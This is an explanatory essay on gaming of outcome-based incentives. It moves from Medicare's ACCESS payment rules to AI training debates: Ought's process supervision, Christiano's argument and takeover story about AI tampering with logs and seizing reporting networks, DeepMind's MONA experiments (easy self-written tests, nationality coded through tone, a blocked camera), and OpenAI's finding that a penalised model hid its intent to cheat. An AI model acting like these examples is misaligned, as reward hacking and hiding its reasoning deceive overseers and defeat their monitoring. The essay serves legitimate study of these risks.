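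To get the full payment from CMS, an organisation must bring at least 50% of its patients to all their required targets. For example, a patient who starts with a systolic blood pressure of 160 has to reach 145 or less. CMS measures improvement from each patient's starting point so that organisations have less reason to avoid very ill people. It counts patients who drop out as failures, so an organisation can't improve its rate by losing difficult patients. CMS also pays less if too many patients get substitute treatment elsewhere, and it plans to publish each organisation's risk-adjusted results.

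These rules deal with several methods that surgeons and job-training centres used to raise their scores, but timing remains a weakness. Organisations can submit final blood pressure results from 90 days before the end of the year to 60 days after it, and an early success still counts if the patient later gets worse. For pain and depression, they can submit results up to 180 days early.

Blood pressure also varies from day to day, and people are more likely to qualify on a day when their reading is unusually high. Suppose patients' true averages have a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 12, and a single reading varies around the true average with a standard deviation of 10. Someone who measured 160 at the start has an expected true average of about 152. Without treatment, about 29% of such patients would measure 145 or less on a later day. If the organisation could take three readings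 on different days and submit the lowest, about 56% would reach the target. CMS could prevent this by averaging several readings at the start and several at the end.

Another problem is that once an organisation reaches the 50% threshold, it gets no more payment for helping additional patients, although doing so may improve the published results. CMS says the threshold rises with each year of participation, but has set it at 50% for everyone until the end of 2027.

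Criticism of ACCESS has been milder than criticism of WISeR. In *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, Barr (2026) argues that CMS is adding financial risk faster than many providers can build the data systems they need, and cites ACCESS as one example. In Hospice News' *CMS Adds New Chronic Condition Options to ACCESS Model* (2026), two leaders of the Center to Advance Palliative Care say that patients whose needs increase should leave the programme and get more care in person. The payment rules may discourage this, because a patient who chooses to leave the programme counts as a failure unless they have become ineligible for it.

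The American Medical Association supports ACCESS. About 160 organisations had joined by September 2026, and insurers covering 165 million people had promised to adopt similar payments, according to Mondaq's *CMS Expands ACCESS Model To Cover More Chronic Conditions*. CMS will add heart failure, chronic lung disease, addiction and smoking in spring 2027. This is before anyone can know whether ACCESS works, because the first patients enrolled in July 2026 and won't complete a full year until July 2027.

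### Who records the result

The party that gains from a good score often records it.

| Case | What earns a good score | What the score can miss | Who records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated bidding | Reported sales and their value | Sales that would have happened anyway | The advertiser |
| AdLlama | Clicks | Purchases | Meta |
| YouTube | Watch time, predicted survey answers | Later regret | YouTube |
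| Intercom's agent | Customers who don't ask for more help | Unsolved problems | Intercom |
| WISeR | Avoided spending | Patients' health | The reviewing company, with audits by CMS |
| ACCESS | Better measurements after a year | Strokes, later relapses | The organisation giving the care, with monitoring by CMS |

Medicare's ACCESS programme uses a measure much closer to patients' health than its WISeR programme does, but the organisations that benefit from good ACCESS results report most of the measurements. Doctors and patients have a strong reason to challenge a wrong refusal under WISeR. Nobody in ACCESS has a similar reason to challenge a reading that understates a patient's blood pressure, because the patient is pleased with the result and the organisation gets paid.

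A buyer can reduce this weakness by checking a sample of the outcomes. CMS could send a random 200 of an organisation's patients to an independent clinic soon after their final readings. If the organisation had reported that 55% met their blood-pressure target and the clinic found 35%, the difference would be about six times the standard error. A shop that pays for resolved cases would get a similarly clear answer by phoning 200 silent customers.

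## Should an AI be trained on its results or on judgements of its work?

Medicare pays organisations in its ACCESS programme for results and lets them choose their methods. Someone training an AI system can also reward results, which is called outcome-based feedback. The alternative, process-based feedback, scores the system on how its work looks to a person or another model before anyone knows the result.

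Outcomes have the advantage that a bank balance is usually harder to fake than a reviewer's approval. Some AI-safety researchers nevertheless consider outcomes the more dangerous signal for very capable systems, because an outcome score rewards any method that works, including methods nobody anticipated or would have allowed. A judge, by contrast, can refuse to approve a plan they don't understand.

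### Ought's case for judging the work

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) points out that people often trust work before seeing any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

Ought gives the example of an AI adviser for a business. An outcome-based adviser would learn which trades, product launches and hires to recommend from the returns that followed. A process-based adviser would learn to imitate decisions that a human supervisor had examined thoroughly with AI tools and judged good in advance. Ought also describes a mixture, in which the supervisor approves several options and a model that predicts long-term results picks one.

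Under the mixed design, a supervisor at the online shop could reject the false message about a rival's kettles, even though it would have raised profit. The prediction could still be wrong, but the system would use it only to choose between messages a person had already accepted.

Apart from the risk of gaming, Ought prefers process because outcomes arrive too late, or never, for many important questions, such as how to govern AI or whether a vaccine will have effects decades later. Systems that learn only from quick results will get better at holding people's attention and persuading them in short conversations, but not at judging consequences thirty years away.

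This approach requires someone to divide a long task into short ones that a person can judge separately, which Ought calls the fundamental problem to solve. Ought also concedes that outcome-based training tends to win. Developers can nearly always improve a single measure by training the whole system on it, but this changes what each part does until nobody can interpret the parts separately. This happened in both image recognition and language processing.

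### How a short task could produce long-range aims

Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who helped develop training on human preferences, made a more specific argument in a 2022 online exchange with the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. He imagined an AI that writes good code and understands servers and users, but is no better than a person at long-term planning.

The owner of an AI that writes code can score the code without running it, by reading it and asking the AI to explain its decisions. Or the owner can run the code and score it on the computing resources it uses and what users report in the first hour. Running the code is much more informative, especially when the AI is a better programmer than its reviewers.

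But the second method also rewards code that hides problems, since a program can score well by altering its logs, deleting complaints or misleading users. The owner may discover some of this later, perhaps by contacting users another way or noticing that they have stopped coming back. The owner could then mark those programs as failures and use them in training.

Christiano worries mainly that this correction may teach the AI to avoid only the tampering that the owner will later discover, rather than all tampering with measurements. Suppose the owner reviews 1,000 programs after a month and catches 80 that tampered with their logs, but misses another 20. The owner trains the AI on the 80, and the next review catches none. The AI may have become honest or switched to the methods that the first review missed, and the owner's records would look the same in both cases.

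An AI that avoids discovery has to consider what its owner will find weeks later, even if each task takes only an hour. The owner has therefore unintentionally trained it to have longer-range aims. Extending the review to a year could extend those aims further, until the only failures left are ones nobody can correct.

The same thing could happen without training on the discovered cases. Suppose 95% of AI systems care only about their current task and tamper whenever it helps, while 5% have long-term aims and behave well for now. Owners who discard the systems they catch tampering will keep the 5%.

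Christiano said he would "wildly guess" a 40% chance of a significant problem with tampering if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. He meant tampering common enough to make AI much less useful, not AI taking control of the world.

In a 2021 story he wrote about where this might lead, AI systems run factories, investments and defence. People can no longer follow what the systems are doing, so they judge them by results. An investment adviser puts a client's money into a fraud. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones corrupt the communications that would have revealed the loss of a city, then let an enemy take it.

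In the story, people respond sensibly by penalising each fraud when it comes to light, adding cameras and auditing the auditors. But the AI systems they are checking also build the new sensors, and eventually seize the whole reporting network. Every report then looks perfect, while people have lost control or died. Christiano presented this as a pessimistic scenario in which AI is harder to make safe and the result is worse than he expected, even though society handles the problem more competently than he expected.

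### Would the owner notice and act?

Edelman's main objection, in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, was that the danger Christiano described would arise only if businesses ignored it. He expected some tampering to be discovered and to alarm people. He also thought tampering would cost employers money, as shoddy accounting does, which would give them a reason to stop it. Climate change is harder to prevent because polluters bear so little of the damage.

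Christiano agreed that risky tampering would almost certainly affect a company's profits. But he expected companies to be able to train away any problem common enough to affect profits, without knowing whether the AI had learned to be honest or to conceal the problem. A company that wanted to investigate further would also have to compete with companies that didn't. He thought companies would probably adopt a relatively easy technical solution if one existed.

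The two mainly disagreed about whether the fix that restores profits also removes the danger. Cursor's experience partly supports Edelman, because the company found two exploits in its coding model and corrected them quickly, but it doesn't show how many the company missed. Edelman's argument is also weaker when misconduct benefits the employer. For example, an online shop that profits from lies about a rival has little financial reason to look for those lies.

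Barak suggested dividing the work between separate AI systems, with one writing code and another looking for bugs, for example. Each proposed change would have to improve something people can understand, such as how fast a website loads, even if they can't follow the code. Christiano also expected such a division of labour, but he compared the arrangement to people with no software experience overseeing senior engineers who care only about looking good today. He was fairly optimistic, but far from certain, that such checks could work.

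Barak and Edelman also argued that an AI scored separately on each task has no reason to do worse on one task to help with a later one. For example, if it writes the tests for its own future code, it gains nothing from writing a bad test now to make its later work easier. This prediction depends on how the developer assigns credit, and Google DeepMind later tested a version of it in an experiment.

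### Scoring steps in mathematics

An early comparison used mathematics, where people can check both the answer and the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on school arithmetic problems. They counted both wrong answers and correct answers reached through at least one wrong step.

The table shows four of their methods. In each case, the model wrote 96 solutions to a problem and a reward model helped choose one.

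| Training method | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| A reward model that had learned from final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human-written solutions, then scores for each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone left many more correct answers with flawed solutions. Training first on human-written solutions removed most of this difference, even when the later training used only final answers. The estimates are noisy because they come from 200 problems per model and the people checking the steps sometimes disagreed. The 12.4% figure would fall to 2.1% if both checkers had to find an error, and rise to 22.8% if one was enough.

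*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more human judgements. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those labels. The model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. A solution with ten steps rated at 98% scores about 0.82, but if one of those steps is rated at 30% instead, the score falls to about 0.25.

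The reward model trained on step scores chose a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when picking from many attempts at each. On recent science and mathematics exams it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also compared smaller models trained on the same solutions. Those trained on step scores again did better, though a large model supplied the labels in that test.

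OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described process supervision as having a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. It cautioned that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions. They didn't train the solution-writing model to maximise the reward models' scores, which is the kind of training most likely to cause gaming.

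Later developers had success training models on final answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training R1-Zero, a reasoning model, with automatic checks of the model's answers and their format. DeepSeek had also tried reward models that scored each step, but abandoned them, partly because of the risk of reward hacking.

Step labels are also expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to calculate them from outcomes. *MM-PRM* (2025), a paper on mathematical problems with images, describes a method that, like VinePPO, makes fresh attempts from each step and scores the step by the share that reach the right answer. This gives detailed step scores and only requires checking answers, but nobody judges whether the step makes sense. In arithmetic that is a fairly small risk, since a model can't change the correct answer. For the same reason, these studies cover accuracy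 and cost much more than tampering.

### Removing the reward for a set-up

DeepMind's experiment concerned plans in which one step makes a later score easier to obtain. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action at step $i$ partly on the rewards that follow it:

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

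where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), instead uses

$$r_i^I + r_i^A$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is a judge's view of how useful the action will be later. The judge must give this view without seeing what the action led to. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the judge can recognise as useful.

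Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for being correct. The program then passes all the easy tests, earning 1.0, but only 60% of the thorough ones, earning 0.6. If later rewards count fully, ordinary training gives the easy tests a total of 1.9 and the thorough ones 1.5, so the AI learns to write easy tests. MONA trains the first step only on its own reward, which is 0.9 for both kinds, so the AI gains nothing by making the tests easy. A judge who notices the difference can also give the thorough tests a higher reward.

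Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model by 2025 standards. Both training methods used the same scores. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse code, according to separate high-quality tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. This result supports Barak and Edelman's point about scoring tasks separately and shows what can go wrong when a developer lets later rewards count.

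In a second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or refused the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, but cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant, whom it was supposed to accept in this data, as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, and an English applicant with the same income and expenses as having "very little disposable income". Swapping the nationalities changed the decisions. With MONA, the model did about as well as anyone could without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

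A third task took place on a simple computer grid and didn't involve a language model. The program was supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in a second block for extra reward. With MONA, the program pushed in only one block, as intended. But when the researchers made the judge's foresight less accurate, the program had to plan further ahead to do well.

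These results are good evidence that ordinary training can find such set-ups and that removing the reward for them can work. They don't show how often such set-ups arise in practice, because the researchers designed all three tasks to contain one. The researchers also told the programming model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for training to improve it.

### The judge's weaknesses

MONA doesn't prevent gaming within a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent can still have a reason to win approval by bad means in this way. Developers therefore need steps short enough for the judge to evaluate. A judge can probably check an email to one customer, but a ten-hour programming job may contain many places to hide a trick.

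Showing the judge the consequences can help prevent deception, as in the experiment where shoppers rated an AI adviser after learning whether their televisions had the promised resolution. But it can also restore the reward for early actions that set up a later one. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judge's opinion with the result of a final decision made by a fixed copy of the model. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to the tone.

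The two findings are compatible. The adviser couldn't change a television's resolution, so the result exposed its lie. But in the loan task, the first step could influence the decision that produced the result. A developer should therefore ask whether the system could have influenced a result before showing it to a judge.

Better forecasts can have the same weakness. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that people betting on the loan model's score in a prediction market might notice the coded nationality. They would correctly predict a high score, and the developer would unknowingly reward the model for using the code.

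Relying on a judge's foresight also means losing good ideas that the judge doesn't recognise. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. A human judge would probably have discouraged it. The same objection applies to process-based feedback in general, and for this reason Christiano accepted that judging an AI's work without using its results may handicap the AI.

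In Go, though, the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. A strange business plan that raises recorded profit may be brilliant or fraudulent. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm, and recommended better monitoring first. That advice becomes less reliable as agents gain ability and access to real systems.

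### Penalising what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can score that reasoning as part of the work. In 2023 OpenAI saw this as a safety benefit, because the model would learn to reason in ways that people endorse. But a model can learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker trained a reasoning model on programming tasks while another model penalised it for writing about its intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the model continued to cheat but concealed its intention. The researchers advised developers not to apply such pressure directly to a model's written reasoning, because this can make the reasoning useless for detecting misconduct.

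The advice is consistent with the results from mathematics. A wrong step in a proof is visible on the page, so a model can avoid the penalty by correcting it, whereas a model that plans to cheat can avoid the penalty by not writing the plan down.

After the loan experiment, DeepMind's researchers similarly advised developers who train against a monitor not to let later rewards influence earlier steps unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. Their result is weaker evidence that penalties cause concealment, because in one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

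### Testing Christiano's argument

These experiments support parts of Christiano's argument by showing that models can learn to set up a favourable evaluation and that penalties can teach them to hide what they are doing. But the longest language-model task in the DeepMind study had two steps, and Baker's team tested concealment from a monitor that read the model's reasoning immediately. Neither study tested whether punishing a model for tampering discovered weeks later gives it aims that last for weeks. There is even less evidence for Christiano's story of machines that seize the reporting network, or for Ought's hope that people can supervise very capable systems by judging small parts of their work.

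Even if MONA worked perfectly, it would remove only one of the reasons training can give a model to plan a set-up. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might still pursue one because of a character it acquired in other training.

Christiano thought that researchers could probably test whether an agent had stopped tampering or had only learned to avoid detection. They could give agents several ways to falsify a log, some of which would be discovered within a day and others after a week, and penalise only the tampering they found within a day. They could then offer the agents methods of tampering that they had never seen in training. An honest agent would refuse them all, while one that had learned to avoid detection would use those that take a week to discover. If the researchers then penalised everything found within a week, they could see whether the agents became honest or switched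 to methods that take a month to discover.
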